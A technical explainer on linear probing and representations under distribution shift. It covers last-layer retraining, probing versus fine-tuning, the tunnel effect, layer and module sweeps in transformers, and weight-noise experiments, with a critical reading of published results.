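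A test of whether a network uses a feature must keep the network's own final layer. Kirichenko and colleagues ran such a test on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey at test time. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained only on images whose backgrounds matched the birds, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained on birds without backgrounds reached 95.5%. The final layer therefore did use the bird, but the background could outweigh it when the two conflicted. The same happened when the task was to name the background and the bird was the shortcut, so the result doesn't depend on backgrounds being easier to learn.

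### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues argued that the final layer often caused failures under shift, and that refitting it on a small balanced set, as they did for Waterbirds, could be a general fix. They called this method Deep Feature Reweighting. Before 2022, researchers had often blamed such failures on the features a network had learned, and many proposed remedies retrained the whole network.

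The balanced set came from validation data that the network hadn't trained on, which worked significantly better than reusing the training data. Because the set was small compared with the number of features, the layer was fitted with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which sets many of them to zero. The final weights were the average of ten fits on different balanced subsets.

On Waterbirds, the new layer recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. Results on three other datasets were more varied. In CelebA, the task is to tell from a photograph of a face whether the hair is blond, and the shortcut is gender, since blond men make up only 1% of the images. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is words such as "never". In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is the mention of groups such as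 women or Muslims.

| Accuracy on the worst group | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with its own readout | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Same representations, refitted last layer | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Whole network trained with group labels | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

The bottom row shows Group DRO, which gives extra weight during training to the groups with the highest loss. It can serve as a rough ceiling. Refitting came within about three points of it on MultiNLI and within one point on the other two. On CivilComments, the worst group was still 17 points below the refitted layer's average accuracy of 87.2%. But training the whole network didn't help that group either, so this gap is weak evidence of a fault in the representation.

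Refitting also lowered average accuracy at the training proportions, from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments. The two-feature example has the same trade-off, since a probe that ignores the shortcut is 15 points less accurate on the original data.

High accuracy after refitting doesn't always mean that the network learned the feature from its training data. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this using images that joined an easy digit to a harder picture. As a baseline, they trained a network on the easy digits alone and then refitted its last layer for the harder pictures. It scored 92.5% when the harder picture was another digit, 92.1% for clothing, and 61.4% for cars and trucks. When the easy digit predicted the label perfectly in training, a network trained on the joined images clearly beat this baseline only for digits, at about 99%. Its success on clothing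 could therefore have come from general-purpose features that any digit classifier learns. When the easy digit predicted the label 95% or 99% of the time, the network trained on the joined images beat the baseline on all three kinds.

Refitting the last layer also helped more with some shifts than with others. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and refitted its last layer on a mix of ordinary photographs and versions with the texture removed. On ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as drawings and sculptures, accuracy rose from 23.8% to 27.2%. Training the whole network on the same mix gave 27.6%, so refitting the last layer achieved almost all of that gain. On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, refitting the last layer raised accuracy only from 39.8% to 40.7%, while training the whole network gave 45.7%, so most of that gain required different features.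 Neither method was trained on the test distribution, but both used the same training data.

### Refitting on an unseen domain

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski reached a similar conclusion about a different kind of shift in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022). They used four image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs and drawings. They trained a ResNet-50 on all but one domain and tested it on the one left out.

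They compared three procedures:

- They trained the whole network without the test domain, as usual.
- They trained the features without the test domain, froze them, and fitted a new linear layer on all the domains, including separate examples from the test domain.
- They trained the whole network on all the domains, which removes the shift and provides a ceiling.

Refitting the last layer improved on the best existing results by roughly 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to the ceiling and sometimes exceeded it, but it fell about five points short on a few domains. Most of the recoverable loss was therefore in the readout.

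A linear layer might be able to fit almost anything if the network has enough features, so Rosenfeld and colleagues repeated the refit on a network that had only general pretraining. Its features did not reliably give good accuracy. The number of features was therefore not enough to explain the original result, and the useful features came from training on the other domains. This baseline serves the same purpose as the network trained only on easy digits, but here the result supports the original claim.

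The paper also concludes that a small amount of data from the new domain would be enough to retrain the last layer. The experiment doesn't test that, because it used 80% of the data in each domain for fitting and 20% for testing.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also compared the weights of the best linear classifier for each domain. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two classifiers point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The average was between 0.78 and 0.86 on one collection, PACS, but only between 0.20 and 0.44 on another, VLCS. They then rescaled the representations of each domain e:

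r̃(x) = Σₑ^(−1/2) (r(x) − μₑ)

Here μₑ is the domain's mean representation and Σₑ is its covariance matrix. The adjustment gives every domain the same mean and spread, and needs no class labels. Similarity on VLCS rose to between 0.59 and 0.72.

A method built on this adjustment raised the accuracy of a linear layer trained without data from the test domain. The gain averaged about three points across the four domains of the Office-Home collection. On VLCS, average accuracy hardly changed, even though the weight vectors were much better aligned. Similarity between weight vectors is therefore an unreliable substitute for measuring accuracy. When features are strongly correlated, quite different weights can produce the same predictions.

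### Probing against fine-tuning

So far the features have come from a network trained on the task. Another common approach starts with a network pretrained on a large general dataset. The user can either freeze it and fit a linear probe for the new task, or fine-tune it, which means continuing to train all its weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared the two on ten shifts in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They fitted both on the original data only, so all the probing results are carried-over results.

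Fine-tuning was better on the original data, with an average accuracy of 85.1% against 82.9% for probing. Under shift, probing was better, at 66.2% against 59.3%. Some of the individual results were:

| Original data → new data | Fine-tuned, original | Probe, original | Fine-tuned, new | Probe, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, collected in almost the same way | 97.3% | 91.8% | 92.3% | 82.7% |
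| ImageNet → ImageNetV2, also a close copy | 81.7% | 79.7% | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| Living-17, some species → other species of the same animals | 97.1% | 96.5% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-R | 81.7% | 79.7% | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| DomainNet, sketches → photographs, clip art and paintings | 84.5% | 89.4% | 55.5% | 79.7% |

Probing did better on eight of the ten shifts and worse on the two where the new data closely resembled the old. Its average advantage is somewhat misleading because three datasets account for most of it. DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each favoured probing by about 18 to 24 points, while the average advantage across the other seven shifts was about one point.

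Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a theory of how fine-tuning distorts features. In a small example of this, each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the target is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained representation is the single number r = b x₁ + x₂ with b = 1, so r equals the target. The head multiplies r by v, which starts at 0. In every training example, x₂ is 0.

A linear probe changes only v, which reaches 1, and it then predicts correctly for every input. Fine-tuning changes v and b together and stops when vb = 1. The weight on x₂ stays fixed because the training examples provide no gradient for it. With very small training steps, b² − v² stays at its starting value of 1, so training ends with v ≈ 0.79 and b ≈ 1.27. The network fits the training data perfectly, but for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it predicts 0.79 instead of 1. This error occurs because the head adapted to the training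 inputs' features, which changed during fine-tuning, while this input's features stayed the same.

This suggests fitting the probe first and starting fine-tuning from its weights. In the example, v is then already 1 and the training error is zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change the weights. In the experiments, this two-step method had the highest average accuracy, with 85.7% on the original data and 68.9% under shift.

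Other measurements support the theory to different degrees. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the representations of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, a difference in the predicted direction but of only about 12%. The two-step method moved both by less than a tenth as much. Stopping fine-tuning when accuracy on the shifted data was highest raised its average accuracy there only to 61.3%, so training for too long wasn't the main problem.

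The advantage of probing also depends on good pretrained features. With an older pretrained network whose ImageNet accuracy was ten points lower, fine-tuning did better than probing on both versions of Living-17, scoring 71% against 66% on the unfamiliar species. The theory assumes that pretraining covered inputs like those in both datasets, which is plausible for sketches and common animals but less so for specialised data.

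Kumar and colleagues didn't refit a head on the shifted data, so their experiments can't show how much information the representations lost during fine-tuning. Rosenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that much of the information can survive. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning distorted the features, while Rosenfeld and colleagues found that fine-tuned features were good enough. These findings are compatible because a new head can compensate for distortion if it has labels from the shifted data.

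### Limits found in later work

Later studies have narrowed the claim that retraining the last layer is enough. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied Deep Feature Reweighting to medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but remained susceptible to shortcuts. A better worst-group score therefore doesn't prove that the new layer doesn't rely on the shortcut.

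A refitted probe's score also depends on which layer it reads. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, refitted probes throughout frozen networks and found that earlier layers of ResNets beat the last layer by 1.6 to 16.8 points on four datasets. For vision transformers, the difference ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 points on three datasets. Uselis and Oh don't dispute that refitting the last layer helps, but a low score there can mean that later layers discarded information that the network had extracted earlier.

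### Probes that detect a shift

A probe can also predict which dataset an input came from. If it does better than guessing on held-out examples, the two datasets differ. Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, using GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled as positive or negative.

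Sentiment140's creators labelled its 1.6 million training tweets automatically from emoticons, which they then removed from the text. Human readers labelled the 359 test tweets, which mention subjects from a chosen list. Vargas and colleagues fitted a probe on 200 tweets from each set and tested it on 319 others, with positive and negative tweets balanced.

| GPT-2's weights | Accuracy at telling the two sources apart |
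|---|---|
| Random | 86.9% |
| Pretrained | 91.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the automatically labelled tweets | 92.3% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The random network scores 36.9 points above that, and the pretrained network scores 41.4 points above it. Pretraining therefore adds only 4.5 points, so the 91.4% is very weak evidence that GPT-2 learned to recognise this shift. The two sources probably differ in simple ways, such as vocabulary or length, that remain detectable after the text passes through random weights.

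The conclusion that the datasets differ holds despite the random result. If a fixed function of the tweets has a different distribution in each part, the tweets must have different distributions too, whether or not the function was trained. If the only goal is to detect a difference, a random network or a simple word count might be almost as good as a language model.

Detecting a shift also doesn't show that it does any harm. Vargas and colleagues fitted sentiment probes as well, and their results allow the same split as before. A probe on pretrained GPT-2, fitted on 20,000 automatically labelled tweets, scored 76.4% on other tweets of that kind. Carried over to the hand-labelled tweets, it scored 78.7%. A probe refitted on 300 hand-labelled tweets and tested on the remaining 59 scored 86.3%. In points, the split is

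76.4 − 78.7 = (76.4 − 86.3) + (86.3 − 78.7)

or −2.3 = −9.9 + 7.6. Accuracy went up under the shift, so someone who looked only at the carried-over probe would see no problem. Yet better weights were available and would have added 7.6 points. The negative first part suggests that the hand-labelled tweets were easier, probably in part because emoticons are unreliable labels. (One tweet with a negative label reads "I'm crying right now, LOL!" and continues with praise.)

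These figures are less precise than they look. The refitted score is an average over 50 random splits, with a reported standard error of 0.55 points, but every split reused the same 359 tweets. For 359 independent tweets, the ordinary standard error at this accuracy would be about 1.8 points. Accuracy also depended on the number of labels, rising by about 8% in relative terms when they increased from 100 to 300.

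Random features were much less useful for sentiment. A probe refitted on GPT-2 with random weights scored 57.8%, compared with 86.3% on the pretrained model. Pretraining therefore helped a lot with reading sentiment but only a little with telling the sources apart, a difference that can be seen only by comparing against the random baselines.

When both methods used the automatic labels, Vargas and colleagues' fine-tuned network scored 84.1% and the carried-over probe 78.7%. This shift therefore favoured fine-tuning, unlike most of those that Kumar and colleagues tested. Vargas and colleagues also report that probing beat fine-tuning, with a score of 86.3%, but that probe learned from hand-labelled tweets, while the fine-tuned network had only the automatic labels.

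A harmful shift can also go undetected. In the two-feature example, if both labels are equally common, each feature has an average of zero in both datasets, and only the relation between the features and the label has changed. A logistic regression trained to tell the datasets apart from these features ends up with weights of zero and does no better than chance, although the carried-over probe loses 45 points. A nonlinear detector could use how often the features agree with each other, which is 77% of the time in the original data and 50% in the new data, but it would still identify the source correctly only about 64% of the time.

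## Comparing layers under distribution shift

If a refitted probe scores poorly at the last layer, the network may never have extracted the information, or it may have extracted it and then discarded it. Probing earlier layers can distinguish these cases. Several studies have found that an earlier layer often does better than the last one on shifted data, but how much of that advantage a user could get in practice depends on how the researchers picked the layer.

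### Running a layer sweep

In a layer sweep, a researcher fits one probe per layer on the original data and plots held-out accuracy against depth. They then add a second curve for the shifted data, using either the original probes or probes refitted on that data. If the shifted data contain new classes, the probes must be refitted.

Suppose a sweep of a five-layer network gives these accuracies:

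| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 50% | 70% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Shifted data, refitted probes | 40% | 55% | 60% | 54% | 48% |

The second curve is lower at every layer, which may only mean that the shifted data are harder. Its change of direction after layer 3 is more informative, because accuracy on the shifted data then drops by 12 points while the original classes become easier to separate. If the second curve had stayed near 40% at every layer, we would have no sign that the network had ever extracted the missing information.

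The drop doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a nonlinear probe at the last layer might still recover it.

### The tunnel effect

Training rewards a classifier for separating its classes, but not for preserving differences within a class. A network that only has to tell cats from trucks can discard information about a cat's breed. In the extreme case, the network maps every image of a class to the same point. The points for ten classes span at most nine dimensions, and a probe couldn't recover a cat's breed from them.

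Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) first stated this pattern in general terms in *The Tunnel Effect*. They argued that large image classifiers split into two parts. The early layers, which they called the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, the tunnel, compress the result. They placed the start of the tunnel at the layer where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, the tunnel started at layer 7 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. In the 34-layer ResNet-34, it started at layer 20 on CIFAR-10 and layer 29 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

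To measure compression, they counted the directions in which the representations varied by more than a thousandth of the largest variation. In the tunnel, this count fell to roughly the number of classes. They then refitted probes on ten CIFAR-100 classes that the CIFAR-10 networks had not been trained on. In most experiments, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell along with the count.

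Training on fewer classes made the tunnel longer, as the explanation predicts. Adding layers to a fully connected network also lengthened the tunnel, which started at the fourth layer regardless of the network's depth. But the trained weights in the tunnel still mattered, since resetting them to their initial values badly damaged the network's accuracy.

The evidence is mixed on whether the tunnel compresses in the same way for every task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five classes and then on five others, saving the weights after each task. Combining the first extractor with the second tunnel gave 92.5% accuracy on the first task, compared with 92.0% without the swap. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried a similar swap in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, using a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell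 from 64.0% to 37.6%, so those later layers had learned something specific to their task.

### What strengthens or weakens the effect

Harun and colleagues suspected that the tunnel effect depended on the small images and few classes used to demonstrate it. They trained 64 networks, mostly on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, and tested each on eight other datasets with refitted probes. The experiments used 8,604 probes in total.

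They also objected to defining the tunnel by accuracy on the original data. In one of their networks, the probe reached 95% of final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on the other datasets had been falling since layer 9. Their main measure therefore uses only the shifted curve:

share retained = 100 × (accuracy at the last layer / accuracy at the best layer)

In the five-layer example, this is 48/60, or 80%. Another of their measures is the correlation between the two curves across layers. It is 0.62 in the example and would be 1 if the curves rose and fell in proportion. Neither measure shows whether a network is accurate. For example, a network with 20% accuracy at every layer would retain 100%. Harun and colleagues therefore also subtracted the accuracy of guessing from the accuracies on the original and shifted data, then multiplied the two results.

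Averaged over the eight datasets, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80%, and only four retained at least 95%. Some of the paired comparisons were:

| Change to the network or its training | Share retained before | Share retained after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random crops and mirror images to the training data | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Stop shrinking the feature maps in the first two stages (for 32-pixel images) | 64.9% | 84.4% |
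| Use a VGG with 17 layers instead of 11 | 89.2% | 69.4% |
| Use ResNet-34 instead of the 11-layer VGG, which gives more parameters per training image | 87.2% | 62.8% |

The number of classes mattered most in an analysis of all the variables together. Spreading a fixed training set of 10,000 images over 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the effect. Increasing the number of images per class from 100 to 700 changed little. Higher resolution changed the share retained slightly but the combined accuracy measure a lot.

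The table's last row doesn't isolate the effect of the number of parameters, because ResNet-34 is also much deeper and has a different design. In the joint analysis, parameters per image played only a minor role. The significance tests also treat a network's results on eight datasets as independent, although they all come from the same weights, so the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent comparisons would provide.

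Harun and colleagues tested eight widely used networks pretrained on the full thousand-class ImageNet and found the tunnel effect only in the two versions of ResNet-50, where it was weak. They concluded that the tunnel shrinks as the training data become more diverse and can disappear. A tunnel in a small CIFAR network is therefore weak evidence that a large pretrained network has one.

### The same classes in changed images

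In both these studies, the shift consisted mainly of new classes. A network that never had to recognise those classes had no need to keep the information that would distinguish them, and discarding it doesn't imply that the network will fail on foggy photographs of the classes it was trained on.

Uselis and Oh tested shifts of this other kind. They fitted linear probes to frozen networks at every layer, calling those before the last layer "intermediate layer classifiers". Their test sets were:

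- CMNIST, which consists of coloured digits
- Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiCelebA, a version of CelebA with several shortcuts
- CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C, the corrupted versions of the CIFAR sets
- ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Cue-Conflict and ImageNet-Silhouette, which contain unusual photographs, artistic renditions, objects with misleading textures, and outlines

(The paper counts nine datasets but lists these ten.)

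In the "few-shot" design, they refitted the probes on shifted data. With plenty of such data, the best earlier layer compared with the last layer as follows:

| Gain over the last layer, in points | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10C | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100C | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| MultiCelebA (worst group) | +6.3 | – |

The large gain on CMNIST fits the idea that later layers discard information that isn't needed for the original task. The task is to tell whether a digit is at least 5, but colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does. A network that relies on colour can therefore lose the digit's shape and still predict most training labels correctly. The ResNet results don't carry over to vision transformers, where the gains were close to zero.

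Earlier layers of a ResNet also give a probe more features. In a ResNet-18 tested on CIFAR-10C, layer 6 had 4,096 features and the last layer had 512. Uselis and Oh reduced every layer to its 512 leading principal components and refitted the probes. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 74.6% at layer 6 and stayed at 69.9% at the last layer. The extra features therefore explained little of layer 6's advantage, but this control covered only one network and one dataset.

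On the ResNet-18's last layer, adding a hidden layer of 512 units to the probe raised accuracy on CIFAR-10C only from 70.3% to 71.0%, still well below the 75.7% of a linear probe two layers earlier. The last layer had probably lost information rather than merely rearranged it.

In the "zero-shot" design, the probes learned only from the original training data, so they were carried-over probes. Uselis and Oh used labelled shifted data to choose the layer. The differences in worst-group accuracy were large:

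| | Network's own readout | Carried-over probe, last layer | Carried-over probe, best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | – | 20.8% | 46.0% |

Gains were smaller on the other datasets. They averaged 2 to 5 points on CIFAR-10C, depending on the network. On CIFAR-100C, they were 3 points for a ResNet-18 and 1 point for a vision transformer. They were about 2 points on the cue-conflict and silhouette images, 0.9 on ImageNet-A and 0.3 on ImageNet-R.

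In the zero-shot design, an earlier layer can score higher than a later one without containing more information. On Waterbirds, probes fitted on the original data and carried over scored 86.7% at layer 7 and 79.4% at layer 8, the last before the readout. Refitted probes scored 94.0% and 93.9%. The bird type was about equally easy to decode from both layers, but the carried-over probe relied less on the background at layer 7. On CMNIST, by contrast, even refitted probes did much better at an earlier layer.

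Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layer is more sensitive to the shift than earlier layers. For each group of images, such as blond men in CelebA, they compared the average distance between training and test representations with the average distance among training representations. In small groups, these two distances differed most at the last layer. However, the training and test images belong to the same group, so the difference could come from the network memorising the few training examples, which Uselis and Oh also mention as a possible cause. Memorisation would also explain why carried-over probes do badly at the last layer, since they learn from the images the network would have memorised.

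### Where to probe inside a transformer block

Researchers can attach a probe at several points in each transformer block. The block first uses attention to combine information across image patches and adds the result to its input. It then normalises the sum, expands it to four times the width, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks it back, and adds the result to the un-normalised sum. Researchers usually probe the block's final output.

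Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, compared eight positions in each block of a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. They refitted probes on 11 datasets and recorded the best accuracy over all layers for each position. Four of the positions gave these results:

| Dataset | Block output | Normalised input to the expansion | After the nonlinear function | After shrinking |
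|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 92.2% | 85.3% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 with motion blur | 67.8% | 67.8% | 71.2% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10 with speckle noise | 59.8% | 60.0% | 63.4% | 58.0% |
| DomainNet sketches | 33.0% | 33.1% | 34.9% | 28.5% |
| Pets | 89.2% | 89.5% | 83.5% | 85.8% |

The position after the nonlinear function was best on the corrupted images and sketches but clearly worse on ordinary photographs of pets. Odonnat and colleagues recommend the normalised input as the safer choice when the shift is hard to detect. Its advantage over the block output is small, though, and the standard error is roughly one point because each corrupted test set had about 2,000 images.

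Width may explain some of the result, since the representation has 3,072 numbers after the nonlinear function and 768 at the block output. It also has 3,072 just before the nonlinear function, where probes did two to four points worse on the corrupted images and sketches than they did after it. This doesn't rule out width, because those 3,072 numbers are a linear function of the 768 normalised ones and so add nothing a linear probe can use. The extra width only becomes useful after the nonlinear step, where even random features can help. Repeating the comparison on a randomly initialised copy of the model would show how much of the gain came from training.

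Odonnat and colleagues also ran sweeps before and after fine-tuning the network on each dataset. Before fine-tuning, accuracy fell in the later layers on the harder datasets, but afterwards it was highest at the end of the network. Earlier work had attributed the advantage of middle layers to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of its input. This network wasn't trained that way, so there must be another cause, and the fine-tuning result points to a mismatch between the training data and the new data. The result doesn't show whether the mismatch lies in unfamiliar images or unfamiliar classes, because fine-tuning trains the network on both. The claim that a larger shift does more damage is weaker still, because Odonnat and colleagues ranked the shifts by accuracy after fine-tuning, which also depends on how difficult each dataset is.

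### Choosing a layer without shifted labels

When a layer is chosen for having the best test accuracy, that accuracy tends to overestimate its true accuracy. Suppose twelve layers are equally good and each probe's measured accuracy has a standard error of two points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the twelve will be about 1.6 standard errors, or 3.3 points, too high on average. Since the probes share the same test images, their errors are correlated, and with a correlation of 0.75 the excess would be about 1.6 points. A search over twelve blocks and eight positions has 96 candidates, which raises the excess for independent errors to 2.5 standard errors.

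A researcher can remove this bias by choosing the layer on one part of the labelled shifted examples and testing it on another. If the probes are refitted, the fitting needs a third part. The result still depends on having labelled shifted data, so it doesn't show what a user could achieve before the shift occurs.

Uselis and Oh chose the layer on the test set itself for the refitted gains listed above and for the ImageNet variants. In the other zero-shot experiments, they chose it on separate shifted data. In a further comparison, they used all the available shifted data, excluding the test set, both to refit and to choose the layer. The gains in worst-group accuracy were then 0.1 points on Waterbirds, 1.1 on CelebA and 3.2 on MultiCelebA. The previous gain on MultiCelebA was 6.3 points, but the earlier layer scored about 79.5% both times, so the smaller gain seems to come from a better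 last-layer baseline.

The results with scarce data need the same caution. When at most 3% of the shifted data was used for fitting, an earlier layer beat the last one by 27 points on MultiCelebA. But the remaining data, at least 97%, was used to choose the layer and the settings. That choice would be less reliable if only a few labels were available, and anyone who had all the labels would use more of them for fitting.

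Choosing the layer by a fixed rule avoids searching for the best one. On Waterbirds, always using layer 7 gave 86.7% in the zero-shot design, almost as much as the 87.1% from the best layer. But the best layer varied between datasets, and often differed between CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C even for the same kind of corruption.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested fixed rules for where to probe on a larger scale in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They used 15 vision networks on 18 datasets, and nine language models on 24 text-classification tasks. For vision, they probed after the nonlinear function in the last block. For language, they probed the normalised input to the expansion, 60% of the way through the network. They call the gain from the best location an "oracle" gain, because finding that location requires the test results.

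| Probe location | Share of the oracle gain, vision | Share of the oracle gain, language |
|---|---|---|
| Block output, best layer | 31.9% | 39.3% |
| Fixed position and layer | 41.9% | 86.0% |
| Same position, best layer | 78.1% | 99.8% |

The fixed rule improved on the last block's output in 63.7% of the 270 combinations of vision network and dataset. For language models, it raised average accuracy by 2.4 points. Odonnat and colleagues derived both rules from the same results they used to evaluate them. The 60% figure, for example, is the average best depth of the nine language models they tested. The rules may therefore help less often on new models and tasks.

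The vision rule is also hard to reconcile with an earlier study by the same authors, in which accuracy after the nonlinear function fell sharply in the final layers under strong shift. One possible reason is that the earlier experiments used the CLS vector and the later ones averaged the patch vectors.

In a separate test, they applied probes trained on clean CIFAR-10 images to images with five kinds of corruption. As severity increased, the oracle gain grew and the best location moved to earlier layers. This is more direct evidence about shift than their finding that gains are larger on datasets with more probing errors (a rank correlation of 0.87). Some correlation there is unavoidable, because a probe that is already 99.7% accurate can gain at most 0.3 points.

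The fixed rule achieved little of the possible gain on corrupted images. For four networks of about 307 million parameters, its average gain across three corrupted datasets was 0.2 points, compared with about 1.5 for the best location. The rule did better on DomainNet and on datasets from WILDS, with an average gain of 1.8 points across 28 comparisons.

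## Adding noise to the weights and reading the result

Because weight noise doesn't change the inputs, harder data can't explain a loss of accuracy under noise. But the result still depends on the original size of the weights, which parameters received noise, and whether the probe was retrained on the noisy network.

### The procedure

A researcher first chooses whether to add noise to the readout, all the earlier layers, or every parameter. Noise in the readout alone can't change the score of a probe on the last layer, so any drop in the model's performance comes from the readout. Checking that the probe's score stays the same is also a useful test of the code. Noise in the earlier layers leaves the readout's weights intact but changes the representations they multiply. Noise in every parameter changes both the weights and the representations. That experiment alone can't show how much of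 the drop came from the readout's own noise, so it's worth running all three versions.

The results should include the standard deviation of the weights in each layer, whether the noise is absolute or relative, because a noise level such as σ = 0.01 is hard to interpret without it.

The noise levels should range from one too small to have a noticeable effect to one large enough to reduce accuracy to chance, with a roughly constant ratio between successive levels. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 17 levels from 0.0001 to 1.

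Each noise level needs at least ten independent draws, each added to a fresh copy of the trained weights. Otherwise the noise accumulates, and after ten additions it is √10, or about 3.2, times as large as intended. If accuracy varies between draws with a standard deviation of six points, the average of ten draws has a standard error of 1.9 points. Testing the readout and all the probes on the same ten noisy networks gives more precise estimates of the differences between them, because a bad draw usually lowers all the scores.

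Adding noise to a network with batch normalisation, which ResNets normally use, also requires deciding whether to re-estimate the stored statistics. Batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each unit's input, divides by a stored standard deviation, and applies a trainable gain and offset. The stored values come from training images that passed through the clean network, so they are wrong for the noisy one. The error can be large. If the inputs to a layer have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then on average half the variance that weight noise adds to each unit's sum comes from a shift that is the same for every image. Re-estimating the mean would remove this shift.

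Researchers can keep the stored values or re-estimate them by running unlabelled training images through the noisy network. Re-estimating them slightly repairs the network, so keeping them is the better test of the noise's full effect. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, avoids this problem because it computes the mean and standard deviation afresh for each input.

The last choice is whether to keep the original probe or refit it on each noisy network. Refitting requires a new cross-validated penalty for each draw of noise, since noise can change the scale of the features. As under distribution shift, refitting can recover some of the lost performance. Here the images stay the same, so harder data can't explain any of the remaining loss. Apart from errors in fitting the probes, that loss measures how much linearly available information the noise destroyed.

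### Noise in the readout alone

Suppose the correct class leads another class by a margin m. Noise of size σ in the readout weights gives the gap between the two scores an error with standard deviation √2 σ‖r(x)‖, so the chance that it reverses their order is

P(flip) = Φ(−m / (√2 σ ‖r(x)‖))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The table gives three cases with a margin of 0.5.

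| Length of the representation | σ | Standard deviation of the error in the gap | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.41 | 36% |
| 40, with the readout weights halved | 0.01 | 0.57 | 19% |

With ten classes, any of nine rivals can overtake the correct one, so the chance of a wrong answer is somewhat higher.

The formula gives an average over draws, and single draws can differ widely from it. Each draw of noise applies to every image, and the errors it causes in a class's score on two images have a correlation equal to the cosine similarity of their representations. In a ResNet, the entries of the last representation are never negative, so these correlations can't be negative either. A draw that raises the score for "frog" on one image therefore tends to raise it on most others. Averaging over more draws reduces this variation, but adding more test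 images doesn't.

### The rescaling objection

The table's last row applies the rescaling described earlier. Doubling the weights and constants of the layer before the readout and halving the readout weights leaves every score unchanged, but raises the chance of a flip from 4% to 19%. Sensitivity to absolute noise therefore depends on how the function is expressed as weights, as well as on the function itself.

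Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, made this objection in a debate about flat minima. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move some distance from their trained values, and many researchers had proposed that flat minima generalise better. For a network with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues considered the change

(θ₁, θ₂) → (α θ₁, θ₂/α)

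where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two layers and α is any positive number. Every output stays the same. But if the loss has any curvature at the minimum, some choice of α makes the largest curvature as great as one likes. They also showed that a definition of flatness by volume fails for a different reason, since the region of nearly constant loss around every such minimum is infinitely large.

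The argument carries over directly to weight noise. At a minimum, small Gaussian noise raises the average loss by about

½ σ² (H₁ + H₂)

where H₁ and H₂ are the sums of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights in each layer. After the rescaling, the bracket becomes H₁/α² + α²H₂. If both sums are 50 and α is 2, the total rises from 100 to 212.5, with 12.5 from the first layer and 200 from the second. Two equally fragile layers now look very different, although no prediction has changed. Anyone who wants to claim that the readout is more fragile than the rest of the network has to deal with this.

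In practice, training constrains α. A penalty on large weights, for example, discourages extreme values in any layer. The objection is therefore most serious when the networks being compared have different architectures, activation functions or training recipes.

Relative noise solves the problem in the table, but not in general. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that rescaling single neurons can still change measures of flatness. Suppose a layer has two units whose weights all have size 1, and the noise is proportional to the layer's root-mean-square weight. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the function unchanged but raises the layer's root-mean-square weight from 1 to 7.1, so the second unit receives 7.1 times as much noise.

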